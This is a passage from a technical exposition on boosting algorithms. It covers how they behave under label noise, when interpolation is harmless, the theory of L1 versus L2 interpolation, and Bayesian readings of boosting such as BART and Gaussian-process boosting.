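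Freund later examined LogitBoost on the same problem in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009). LogitBoost gave large weights to the mislabeled large-margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penalizer. Its gentler loss had reduced the imbalance but not removed it.

Long and Servedio proved that a bad data set exists for each loss and noise rate, not that such data are common. They also noted that some of the original algorithms choose their steps differently from the boosters in the proof, so the proof strongly suggests, but does not establish, that those algorithms fail too. Even so, later papers often reported that all convex boosters fail under noise, without mentioning the base classifiers.

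Mansour, Nock and Williamson objected to this reading in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022). They extended the negative result to losses that treat the two classes differently, and built a boosting algorithm that can fit several kinds of model with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, its linear votes did no better than chance when $\gamma$ was small, but its decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers predicted as well as possible at every noise rate they tried. They published the paper in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*.

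Trees avoid this problem because each leaf sets its own prediction. If a share $p$ of the clean examples in a leaf is positive, noise at rate $\eta$ changes that share to $\eta + (1-2\eta)p$, which is on the same side of one half as $p$. Mislabeled examples in other leaves don't affect the prediction. In a linear vote, the same two weights determine every score, so a mistake with a large loss on one example can distort the predictions for all the others.

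The demonstration is an easy case because all the correct labels are $+1$. A tree needs only its root, and a linear vote would also succeed if it had a third base classifier that always predicts $+1$. But the argument about leaves is more general. It also explains why the theorem does not contradict the consistency results for AdaBoost, which require base classifiers rich enough to approximate any reasonable score.

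A richer base class does not make boosting safe from noise, however. Mansour and colleagues assumed training on the whole population, where every leaf contains right and wrong labels in the proper proportions. In a finite sample, a leaf may contain a single example with a wrong label, and the tree will then predict that label. Dietterich's C4.5 trees were rich enough to avoid Long and Servedio's trap, and boosting them still went badly at 20% noise. Simple base classifiers can force a bad compromise, while complex ones can fit the wrong labels one by one. (The second is sometimes nearly harmless, if the damage stays close to the mislabeled points.)

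### Boosters that give up on some examples

One remedy is to stop raising the weight of examples that look hopeless. Freund's BrownBoost, from 2001, does this with a loss that is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it. It runs for a fixed amount of "time" $c$, and gives an example with $z = yF(x)$ the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z+s)^2}{c}\right),$$

where $s$ is the time left. Suppose that $c = 4$ and $s = 1$. As an example's $z$ falls from −1 to −5, BrownBoost divides its weight by about 55, whereas AdaBoost multiplies it by 55. The cost is that the user has to choose $c$, which amounts to guessing how noisy the labels are. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), by Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, reports experiments in BrownBoost's favour and offers a rule of thumb for setting its parameters.

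Other methods avoid a different condition of the theorem. The "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, is convex but falls without limit. With noise at rate $\eta$ its expected value is

$$(1-\eta)(1-z) + \eta(1+z) = 1-(1-2\eta)z ,$$

so random flips change the slope but not which vote is best. Unfortunately, this loss rewards a larger score on an example that is already right as much as it rewards correcting a mistake, and it can classify poorly even when all the labels are clean.

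Some boosters build branching programs, which sort examples into bins through a series of tests. These boosters provably tolerate random noise at any rate below one half. Long and Servedio expected them to work best with a lot of data, because each bin receives only part of the training set.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) introduced RMBoost, which is designed to tolerate label noise and still be accurate on clean data. It maximises the average of $yF(x)$ but keeps every score between −½ and ½ and penalises the total vote. The cap limits how much any one example can affect the fit. With enough data, flipping labels uniformly at random does not raise RMBoost's error. Averaging the paper's published results over eight data sets gives the following error rates.

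| Method | Clean labels | 10% of training labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% |

AdaBoost lost about four points to the noise, a real drop but much smaller than the collapse in the theorem. LogitBoost lost slightly less. With the squared loss, another that is robust in theory, accuracy fell by only two points, but the error was higher to begin with. RMBoost also lost about two points and was the most accurate on average in both columns, though it solves a linear program in every round and scales poorly to large training sets.

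In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to detect wrong labels by recording whether each example's residual is positive or negative in every round. They lower the example's weight if this record looks irregular. They report large gains, such as 91.8% accuracy against 80.9% for the best of the other boosting methods on one data set without added noise. Their theory does not explain these gains, because it assumes the logistic loss. With that loss, an example's residual always has the sign of its label, so the record would be constant for both clean and mislabeled examples.

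Theorists have also changed the requirement on the weak learner, because no procedure can meet the usual one when some labels are random. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) studies the "agnostic" setting, where the weak learner's advantage over guessing only has to be a fixed fraction of the best advantage in a reference class of classifiers, minus a small allowance. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) considers an adversary who can inspect the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. It shows that boosting can turn weak learners that tolerate a less powerful adversary into accurate classifiers that withstand this one. The method uses a "smooth" booster, which never puts most of the weight on a few examples.

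### Which claims noise refutes

Dietterich's experiment refutes the claim that boosting is "immune to overfitting" if that means wrong labels do no harm. The experiment is also evidence against recommending boosting with trees as a default for badly labeled data. Freund and Schapire's phrase "relative (but not complete) immunity" allows for such failures.

The claim that test error usually does not rise with more rounds largely stands. Dietterich did not track the error from round to round, and Long and Servedio's booster can fall to chance accuracy in its first round, so later rounds can't make it worse. Ridgeway's trees and Bickel and Ritov's circles are exceptions, but Mease and Wyner's large trees kept improving for 1,000 rounds with one label in ten flipped. Label noise alone therefore doesn't determine whether test error will rise over many rounds.

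Long and Servedio refute the separate claim that boosting with a convex loss must come close to the lowest possible error whenever the base classifiers can separate the clean data. The claim is false for a fixed, limited base class, even with early stopping or a convex loss that penalizes large errors less heavily. It can still hold for rich base classes with enough data and a suitable number of rounds.

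A user who suspects wrong labels can compare boosting with bagging on held-out data, even if the held-out labels are just as noisy. With two classes and random flips at rate $\eta$, a classifier with a true error of $e$ has an expected measured error of $\eta + (1-2\eta)e$. At 20% noise, true errors of 5% and 10% become expected measured errors of 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks, so the comparison needs more held-out examples, but the better classifier still has the lower expected measured error.

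## Interpolation: when fitting every label does little harm

Boosted trees that fit every training label also fit the incorrect ones. The harm depends on how many new cases each incorrect label affects, and it is easiest to calculate for the nearest-neighbour rule. This rule interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

Suppose random errors flip 10% of all labels, and the training set is so large that a new case and its nearest neighbour almost always have the same correct label. The prediction then disagrees with the new case's observed label when exactly one of the two labels has flipped. This happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%, while the lowest possible error is 10%. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general result in 1967. More data does not remove the extra 8 points, because a closer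 neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label. A vote among the three nearest neighbours would lower the error to 12.2%, but it would overrule most of the wrong training labels and so would no longer interpolate.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, call this kind of overfitting "tempered" because, as the training set grows, the error settles above the lowest possible level. They call overfitting benign if the error approaches that level, and catastrophic if the method becomes useless.

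### How averaging can confine a wrong label

Interpolation restricts a classifier only at the training points. If the email-storing program sent every email it had not stored to a good spam filter, it would still fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and would classify new emails as well as the filter does. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, built such a classifier for a simulation with 4,096 training examples, and its error was 0.1 points above the lowest possible.

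Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that ensembles of large trees come close to this without being designed to. Their main example is Breiman's random forest, which grows each tree on a random resample of the data and chooses each split from a few randomly picked measurements. A large tree isolates a wrongly labeled point in a small box, often a long thin strip, and the strip differs from tree to tree. The majority vote repeats the wrong label only where most of the strips overlap, which is close to the point itself. Wyner and his co-authors call the result "spiked-smooth".

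The argument is less obvious for AdaBoost, whose trees depend on one another. Wyner and colleagues divided 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100 and found that each block's vote alone fitted all the training labels. The full classifier is therefore a weighted average of ten interpolating classifiers, and the later blocks can cancel the first block's mistakes on new cases. This would explain why test error can keep falling after a perfect fit to the training data. They conclude that boosting works "not in spite, but because of interpolation", and recommend large trees, many rounds and no early stopping.

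Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, can cause little error. In one example, 20 training points lie on a 20-by-20 grid, each in its own row and column, and five have the wrong label. If trees split only halfway between neighbouring points, the smallest region they can isolate is one cell. The best interpolating vote is then wrong on five of the 400 cells, or 1.25%. Trees that use only one of the two measurements have to get five whole columns wrong, or 25% of the square.

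With $n$ points, $d$ measurements and a share $q$ of wrong labels, the wrong labels affect at best a share $q\,n/n^d$ of the cells. With two or more measurements, this share vanishes as $n$ grows, so interpolation does not rule out consistency. With a single measurement, the share equals $q$ at any sample size because each point fills its own cell, and every interpolating vote of such trees is exactly the nearest-neighbour rule.

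### The simulations

The calculation gives the best result an interpolating vote could achieve, and Wyner and colleagues used simulations to see how AdaBoost performs. They boosted trees with a depth of up to 8, which allows up to 256 leaves. In two simulations the labels were pure noise. A fifth of the training examples had the minority label, regardless of their measurements, so the best classifier always predicts the majority label. In a third simulation, the probability of one label was 0.9 inside a circle and 0.1 outside it. The table gives error rates on fresh labels. For pure noise, these follow from the share of new cases on which the classifier predicts the minority label. The nearest-neighbour figure for pure noise with 20 measurements is the theoretical limit.

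| Simulation | Training examples | AdaBoost rounds | Lowest possible error | Nearest neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, 2 measurements | 400 | 100 | 20% | 32.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |
| Circle, 2 measurements | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Pure noise, 20 measurements | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 32% | 20.05% | 20.01% |

The run with 20 measurements repeats the design that Mease and Wyner had used to argue against early stopping. AdaBoost predicted the minority label for 14.3% of new cases at round 9, 1.75% at round 100 and 0.08% at round 1,000. Wyner and colleagues also tested it on points 0.1 away from each minority example; two random points in this space are typically about 1.8 apart. Nearest neighbour misclassified all of these nearby points. AdaBoost's errors on them kept falling with more rounds, even after its errors on ordinary test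 points had almost disappeared.

With two measurements, the results support the argument much less well. AdaBoost predicted the minority label on 13% of the square, whereas the smallest cells around the 80 minority points would have covered 0.05%. Its excess error was lower than nearest neighbour's 12.6 points, but it was still 7.8 points.

Pure noise is also an easy test in one respect, since a rule that ignores the data would match the best classifier. In another simulation, the label depended on whether the first two of five measurements summed to more than 1, with 20% noise and 400 training examples. Averaged over 200 repetitions, AdaBoost disagreed with the best classifier on 19% of new cases after ten rounds, when it already interpolated, and on 15% after 100. Its error on fresh labels therefore fell from about 31% to 29%, as expected from the argument. But 29% is closer to nearest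 neighbour's limiting 32% than to the lowest possible 20%. Some of the excess over 20% comes from having only 400 examples to locate the boundary and would remain without interpolation.

### Variety, depth and dimension

Averaging interpolating classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Bagging nearest neighbour barely changes its predictions, because the training example closest to a given point appears in about 63% of resamples. Its label therefore wins the majority vote.

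AdaBoost's blocks differ from one another. In the simulation with five measurements, the average correlation between the blocks' errors was 0.49, compared with 0.81 for groups of trees from a random forest and 0.92 for groups of bagged trees. This pattern is the most important premise of the argument, but it is unproven. Wyner and colleagues saw it in a few data sets but could not say when it holds in general.

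Tree size matters because stumps can't isolate a single point. In the same simulation, the error of boosted stumps started to rise after about 25 rounds. After 250 rounds, they disagreed with the best classifier on 14.1% of new cases, compared with 11.6% for the large trees. These figures come from one run, though Wyner and colleagues write that repeated runs gave the same ordering. The stumps overfitted more, as measured by rising test error, even though they did not fit all the training labels.

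Real data gave a similar result for depth but a weaker one for noise. On 5,404 recorded vowels with five measurements each, test error fell as the trees got deeper, to 9.0% at depth 8. Wyner and colleagues then flipped 100 training labels, about 2.6% of the total.

| Method | Test error, original labels | Test error, 100 labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, depth 8 | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Random forest | 9.4% | 10.0% |
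| Nearest neighbour | 10.5% | 12.6% |

Nearest neighbour's error rose by 2.1 points, as one would expect if each flipped label spoils the whole region closest to it. AdaBoost's error rose by more than half that amount, so its trees only partly confined the damage. On five other data sets with 5% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's error rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points and nearest neighbour's by 0.7 to 2.7. But nearest neighbour is a low standard, and in Dietterich's experiment boosting had already become less accurate than bagging at the same noise level.

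Dimension matters because trees need several measurements to isolate the same point in different ways. Bickel and Ritov's circle data are consistent with this: boosting run for many rounds did badly with two measurements and recovered when they added eight irrelevant ones. They also tested a pure-noise version with 500 two-dimensional points, each with a 20% chance of one label regardless of its location. Boosting without early stopping did slightly better than nearest neighbour.

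### Newer work on interpolating ensembles

Nikolaou's simulation shows that having many measurements does not ensure that fitting every label does little harm. Each example had one informative measurement with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant binary measurements, and label noise made the lowest possible error 15%. The methods in the next table fitted practically every training label. The last column shows how often two classifiers of the same kind, trained on independent samples, gave different predictions for a new case.

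| Method | Excess error | Disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.5 points | 1.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points | 17.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points | 29.5% |
| One full-depth tree | 13.1 points | 30.6% |

Nikolaou distinguishes the label noise a classifier stores from the noise it expresses. All four methods store the same amount, since each can reproduce every training label, but they differ in how much of it affects their predictions for new cases. One way to measure this effect is by the disagreement between independently trained copies of a classifier. A vote of many copies removes the disagreement but keeps any mistake that most of them share.

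In a separate run with a step size of 0.1, boosting's excess error was lowest at round 15, at 1.1 points, and rose to 5.0 points by round 200. After Nikolaou flipped 20% of the labels in two medical data sets, test error also rose during the run, from 10.1% to 14.4% on one and from 9.3% to 16.5% on the other. These results count against a general recommendation to boost without stopping. They don't directly contradict Wyner and colleagues' simulation with 20 measurements, which used continuous measurements and full-sized steps, and nobody has shown which of the differences matters.

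Nikolaou also used disagreement to choose between interpolating methods without held-out labels. The procedure trains each candidate separately on two halves of the data and keeps the one whose two copies agree most often on unlabeled cases. In 225 trials on 15 noisy data sets, the chosen method's error was on average 0.55 points above that of the best candidate, compared with 1.36 points for a single held-out set and 0.56 for five-fold cross-validation. The procedure fails if some candidates are too simple, because two copies of a very rigid classifier agree even when both are wrong. With such candidates included, the gap was 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for cross-validation.

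In *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) proved part of the argument for forests that predict numbers. They first studied trees that always cut a cell in the middle, wherever the data lie. Such trees need a depth of about $2\log_2 n$ to put every training point in its own leaf. For 1,000 points, this means about a million leaves, nearly all of them empty. Forests of trees this deep are inconsistent. If the trees instead cut at the median of the data in each cell, the forest interpolates and is still consistent, because choosing the split directions at random makes the trees differ enough to average out the noise. AdaBoost has no such random choice, so the theorem does not extend to it.

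### The end point of boosting in high dimensions

The theory of boosting's end point doesn't involve trees. Rosset and colleagues showed that when some vote fits every training label, small-step boosting approaches the vote with the largest minimum margin, also called the largest-L1-margin classifier. In *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers*, Liang and Sur (2020) calculated this classifier's error. They replaced the base classifiers' outputs with $p$ normally distributed features and let $p$ grow in proportion to the number of examples $n$.

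A vote can fit all the noisy labels only if $p/n$ is above a threshold, which was about 0.43 in their example. Above it, the error on new cases approaches

$$\Pr\big(c_1\,Y Z_1 + c_2\,Z_2 < 0\big) ,$$

where $Y$ is the label, $Z_1$ is the part of the features that carries information about it, and $Z_2$ is independent noise. The lowest possible error is $\Pr(YZ_1<0)$. The ratio $c_1/c_2$ therefore determines how much error the fitted noise adds. As long as $p/n$ stays fixed, $c_2$ stays above zero and the excess error does not vanish, so overfitting here is tempered.

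The constants depend on the largest margin, and Liang and Sur conclude that this margin governs boosting's error in their model. But the margin itself depends on $p/n$ and the strength of the signal, so the formula does not show that raising the margin on a given data set would lower the error. In the same example, the older margin bound is above 0.5, so it gives no useful guarantee.

Under their limiting formula, boosting on 400 examples takes more than four million rounds to guarantee coming within 10% of the largest margin. Runs of 1,000 rounds may therefore stop well short of the classifier that the theory describes.

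The excess error can vanish if the features increasingly outnumber the examples, but it does so very slowly. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, considered $d$ independent normal features, of which only a few determine the correct label, and random errors in a fixed share of the labels. The share of new cases on which the largest-L1-margin classifier departs from the correct label is close to

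$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{\log(d/n)}} ,$$

where the constant $\kappa$ depends on the noise. Halving it requires $\log(d/n)$ to become four times as large. Starting from 100 features per example, one would need 100 million per example. Classifiers that do not interpolate can do much better on the same problem, and Stojanovic and his co-authors themselves describe the theorem as partly a negative result.

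### L1 and L2 interpolation

The best-known theorems on benign overfitting concern linear regression with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the interpolating solution with the smallest L2 norm predicts almost as well as possible. One requirement is that directions unimportant for prediction far outnumber the training examples. The solution can then fit the noise by spreading it over many tiny coefficients, each with little effect on new predictions.

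Among solutions that fit every label, the one with the smallest L1 norm tends to have fewer, larger nonzero coefficients than the one with the smallest L2 norm. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that with $n$ examples, $d$ normally distributed features and a signal in only a few of them, the L1 solution's excess squared error is close to $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With 400 examples, 20,000 features and no signal, the excess error is about $0.26\,\sigma^2$ for the L1 solution and about $0.02\,\sigma^2$ for the L2 solution.

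With a signal and no noise, the ranking reverses. The L1 solution recovers the signal exactly if it involves few enough features. The L2 solution spreads the signal as thinly as noise and misses about 98% of it, unless the important features vary much more than the rest. Boosting's end point belongs to the L1 family, so the favourable L2 theorems are not evidence that boosting tolerates noise. The L1 recovery result does suggest why boosting might find a few useful base classifiers among thousands.

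Even the slow L1 rate depends on the normal distribution. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved that the excess error of L1 interpolation can grow with the sample size, at least as fast as $\sigma^2\log(n)/9$, when features take only two values, as AdaBoost's base classifiers do. Their example has so many features that every pattern of plus and minus signs over the training examples appears among them. The solution then minimizes its largest residual rather than its average squared residual, so a few extreme errors determine the fit.

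The example requires more than $2n\cdot2^n$ features for $n$ training points, or about 42 million when $n$ is 20. In a simulation with 400 training points and far fewer two-valued features, Wang, Donhauser and Yang found that the error still followed their formula. The failure therefore seems to require an extremely rich set of features.

Large trees form such a set, since they can label the training examples in any pattern. The L1 theory is therefore of little use for them in classification. A single tree that fits every label gives every example a margin of 1, the largest possible, and so does any average of such trees. One full-depth tree and a good forest of interpolating trees have the same L1 margin, although their errors on new cases may differ widely. The theory is informative when the base classifiers can fit the labels only in combination, but the argument of Wyner and colleagues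 is about large trees.

### Which kind of overfitting is harmless

Only the gap between training and test error can be called harmless in itself. A classifier that fits every label has zero training error, so its gap equals its test error and can't be smaller than the lowest error any classifier could achieve. In the pure-noise run with 20 measurements, AdaBoost had a gap of 20.05 points, of which better predictions could have removed only 0.05. Nearest neighbour's gap of 32 points included 12 avoidable points. A large gap on noisy data therefore does not mean that a classifier is bad.

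Excess error is a real loss, and if test error rises during training, stopping earlier would have given a better classifier. Under interpolation, both the excess error and the rise stay small when each wrong label affects few new cases. For boosted trees, the simulations suggest that this requires trees large enough to isolate single examples, enough measurements for different trees to isolate them differently, and wrong labels scattered at random. If the wrong labels cluster in one region, the trees fit them like a real pattern, and averaging the trees doesn't remove the mistake.

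No one has yet proved that AdaBoost with large trees reaches the lowest possible error under such conditions. Bickel and Ritov conjectured in 2008 that boosting, if run forever, comes close to that error when the sample size and the number of measurements grow together, but they did not believe it does when the number of measurements is fixed.

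## Boosting in Bayesian terms: priors, posteriors and averages

Statisticians can use simulations and large-sample theorems to judge a long boosting run by its error on new cases. They can also ask what prior beliefs would make the boosted fit the right conclusion from the data. For boosting with squared error, these beliefs can be written exactly, and they weaken with every round.

### Prior, posterior and posterior mean

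In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists*, Efron describes a physicist who was expecting twin boys and wanted to know the probability that they were identical. Her doctor had said that one third of twins are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins only half the time, so a scan showing two boys is twice as probable if the twins are identical. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor of two, giving even posterior odds, or a probability of one half.

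When the unknown is a number, the posterior is a distribution over its possible values. The average of this distribution is the posterior mean, the guess with the lowest expected squared error. Suppose the prior for an effect is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, and someone measures the effect as 2, with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is $\tfrac{3}{3+1}\times 2 = 1.5$. In general, it is $v/(1+v)$ times the measurement, where $v$ is the prior variance divided by the noise variance.

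### The prior that matches early stopping

Squared-error boosting with a linear smoother also keeps a share of the data. In a direction with eigenvalue $L$, the share after $T$ rounds is $1-(1-L)^T$. Setting the two shares equal gives

$$\frac{v}{1+v} = 1-(1-L)^T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = (1-L)^{-T} - 1 .$$

Boosting stopped at round $T$ therefore gives exactly the posterior mean under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with this variance, independent across directions. The table gives the prior variance as a multiple of the noise variance.

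| Rounds | Direction with $L=0.5$ | Direction with $L=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.11 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ | 23,000 |

After ten rounds, the prior for the weak direction implies that any real pattern there is small compared with the noise, so the fit keeps only about 10% of what the data show. After 1,000 rounds, the prior allows patterns 150 times as large as the noise, and the fit keeps almost all of what the data show. The prior weakens with more rounds until, in the limit, it is flat and the best guess is the data themselves, noise included.

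These are the two directions from the earlier example. One had a squared signal four times the noise variance, and the other had no signal. Error was lowest at round 2, where the implied prior variances, 3 and 0.02, are closest to the true values of 4 and 0.

Bühlmann and Hothorn note that a smoothing spline has two eigenvalues equal to 1. These correspond to the straight-line part of the curve, for which the implied prior variance is infinite from the first round. The number of rounds therefore changes only the implied prior on curvature.

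The algebra predates its use here. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) credit a 1996 paper by Santos with the same result for linear regression fitted by gradient descent. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) extended the equivalence to generic sequences of step sizes in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*.

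The implied prior is unusual because its variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and much faster in some directions than in others. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, corresponds to a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every coefficient. The difference may matter little in practice. Sonthalia and colleagues cite a theorem by Ali and co-authors that the error of the stopped fit is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, given infinitesimal steps and a matching ridge penalty. They also show that stopping early does not help if the fit already includes a large enough ridge penalty.

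A strict Bayesian would choose the prior, and therefore the number of rounds, before seeing the responses. Choosing the number by cross-validation amounts to estimating the prior from the data. This is close to what Efron calls empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior by frequentist methods and then applies Bayes' rule.

### The L1 penalty and the Laplace prior

The Gaussian prior suits boosting with a fixed smoother. When each round instead selects one predictor or base classifier, small-step boosting comes close to a fit with an L1 penalty, and the matching prior is different. It is the Laplace distribution, which gives a weight $\alpha$ the density $\tfrac{1}{2b}e^{-|\alpha|/b}$, with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. With Gaussian noise, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is

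$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - F(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac1b\sum_j|\alpha_j| + \text{constant}.$$

The weights that minimise the penalised squared error therefore maximise the posterior density. Stopping later corresponds to a larger $b$, which again means a wider prior.

The peak of this posterior differs from its mean. Suppose someone measures a single weight as 0.5, with a noise variance of 1 and $b=1$. The penalised fit sets the weight to exactly zero, because moving it away from zero would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. But the posterior is lopsided, with a 63% probability that the weight is positive and a mean of 0.24. In a Gaussian posterior, the peak and mean coincide.

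A Laplace prior also gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero, so someone who held it would not conclude that most base classifiers are irrelevant. The fit is sparse because the posterior's peak is used as the estimate, rather than because of a prior belief that most weights are zero.

### Bayesian additive regression trees

Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008) started from a prior instead of looking for one afterwards. Their method, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), models the response as a sum of a fixed number of trees, 200 by default, plus normally distributed noise. Boosting was their main inspiration, and the prior keeps each tree weak.

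- **Depth.** A node at depth $d$ splits with probability $0.95/(1+d)^2$, which is 95% at the root, 24% one level down and 11% at the next. A tree has two or three leaves with a prior probability of 83%, and five or more with a probability of 3%.
- **Leaf values.** After rescaling the responses to run from −0.5 to 0.5, each leaf value has a normal prior around zero. Its standard deviation is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of trees, or 0.018 for 200 trees.
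- **Noise.** By default, the prior gives a 90% probability that the noise is smaller than the residuals of an ordinary linear regression.

The scales of these priors come from the data, and Chipman and colleagues admit that this is not strictly Bayesian.

The posterior has no usable formula, so they sample from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits models in proportion to their posterior probability.

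1. Take one tree and compute the residuals that the other 199 trees leave.
2. Propose a random change to it: split a leaf (25% of the time), merge two leaves (25%), change a test (40%) or swap the tests of a node and its child (10%).
3. Accept or reject the change by a rule that favours trees with a higher posterior probability.
4. Draw new leaf values from their posterior given the residuals.
5. After doing this for all 200 trees, draw a new noise level.

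They typically discarded the first 200 passes and averaged the predictions of the next 1,000.

Step 4 shrinks leaf values less when the leaf holds more data. If a leaf holds $n$ examples and the noise has a standard deviation of one tenth of the responses' range, the posterior mean of the leaf value is $n/(n+32)$ times the average residual there. This is half the average residual for a leaf with 32 examples and 3% of it for a leaf with one. Boosting's step size shrinks both leaf values by the same factor.

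BART refits trees to residuals, much like boosting, but running it longer has a different effect. Boosting adds a tree in every round and never revises the earlier ones, whereas BART keeps revising the same 200 trees, so extra passes only make its average over a fixed posterior more precise. The number of trees in BART is the counterpart to the number of rounds in boosting. As Chipman and colleagues increased it from one, predictions improved greatly, levelled off and then slowly got worse. The decline is slow partly because the prior for each leaf narrows as trees are added, which keeps the prior for the whole sum the same.

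### How well BART predicts

Chipman and colleagues compared BART with other methods on 42 regression data sets of 96 to 6,806 observations, using 20 random splits of each. For every split, they divided each method's error by the lowest error any method achieved. They tuned every method by cross-validation, except for one version of BART that used default settings.

| Method | Median relative error | 75th percentile |
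|---|---|---|
| BART, tuned | 1.037 | 1.117 |
| Random forest | 1.053 | 1.181 |
| BART, default settings | 1.055 | 1.164 |
| Neural network | 1.055 | 1.195 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.068 | 1.189 |
| Lasso | 1.196 | 1.762 |

BART's advantage over boosting was about 3% at the median. BART's inventors ran the comparison, and they used at most 200 trees for boosting, which is few for the smallest step size they tried, 0.01. BART's good result with default settings is more impressive, because it needed no tuning.

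The order reversed on a classification task, where the goal was to rank chemical compounds by how likely they were to be active. The score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random forests scored 0.768, boosting 0.754, tuned BART 0.748 and default BART 0.725, with a standard error of 0.004.

In a simulation, default BART predicted less accurately than boosting when its prior was a poor match for the data. The response depended on five predictors, and each training set had 100 observations. With ten predictors in total, default BART had a median error of 0.89 and boosting 0.99. With 1,000 predictors, default BART's error rose to 1.48, while boosting's rose only to 1.08 and tuned BART's to 0.99. The default prior was set for far too much noise, because the linear regression that normally sets its scale was not available with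 more predictors than observations.

Chipman and colleagues also ran BART on 100 responses of pure noise. With 10 or 100 predictors, all of its 90% posterior intervals contained the true value of zero or came close. With 1,000 predictors, some intervals at the training points were far from zero, because the prior is built on the assumption that a signal exists. At new points the intervals were very wide and still tended to contain zero. A prior therefore doesn't guarantee protection against fitting noise. In a frequentist check on the ten-predictor problem with a real signal, the 90% posterior intervals contained the truth 87% of the time at training points and 93% at new ones.

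### Where the posterior concentrates

Researchers later studied another frequentist property of BART: whether its posterior concentrates around the true function as the sample grows. A posterior concentrates at a given rate if nearly all of its probability lies within a distance of the truth that shrinks at that rate.

In 2020 Veronika Ročková and Stéphanie van der Pas proved that, for a modified tree prior, the posterior concentrates at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. Their theorem covers functions with at most one degree of smoothness, because trees produce step functions. For a function of five predictors with one degree of smoothness, the best possible error shrinks like $m^{-1/7}$, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of only 1.4. If the function is a sum of single-predictor functions, the rate is $m^{-1/3}$ and the factor is 2.2.

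According to *Generalized Bayesian Additive Regression Trees Models* (2022), functions drawn from BART's prior tend to involve interactions among only a few predictors at a time. The paper suggests that BART performs well because many real problems outside image and speech recognition have this structure. This could also help explain why boosted shallow trees perform well.

### Gradient boosting as Gaussian-process inference

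The prior that matches early stopping changes with the number of rounds. In *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference*, Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova (2022) studied a variant of gradient boosting whose prior stays fixed. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points.

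Unlike ordinary boosting with squared error, their variant uses the same test at all nodes on the same level of a tree, adds random noise to the scores by which it chooses these tests, and multiplies the whole model by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new tree. As the rounds go on, the residuals contain less that a tree could fit, so the noise increasingly determines the tests and the trees become random draws from all possible trees. In the limiting kernel, two points have a high covariance if many of these random trees put them in the same leaf.

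With enough noise, small enough steps and enough rounds, the fit comes close to the posterior mean under this kernel. The distance between them falls exponentially with the number of rounds until only a small remainder is left, which smaller steps reduce. Running this variant longer does not weaken the assumptions, because the repeated shrinking of the model keeps pulling it back towards the prior.

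The method may still overfit, because the limit depends on the assumed ratio of noise to signal. The default settings make the noise variance one ten-thousandth of the kernel's scale, so the limit can follow the training data very closely. Ustimenko and colleagues say they do not analyse how well the method generalises.

To measure uncertainty, they draw a random function from the prior, subtract it and some random noise from the responses, boost on what remains, and add the function back. Repeating this many times shows how much the plausible functions differ at a given point. In the example with a prior variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1, the results have a variance of $\tfrac{1}{16}\times 3 + \tfrac{9}{16}\times 1 = 0.75$, exactly the posterior variance.

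On seven of ten regression data sets, this spread was better than that of ordinary boosting ensembles for recognising cases from a different data set. It was worse on two and equal on one. The method also predicted better on most of the ten. On the concrete data, for example, a single model's error fell from 5.21 to 4.36.

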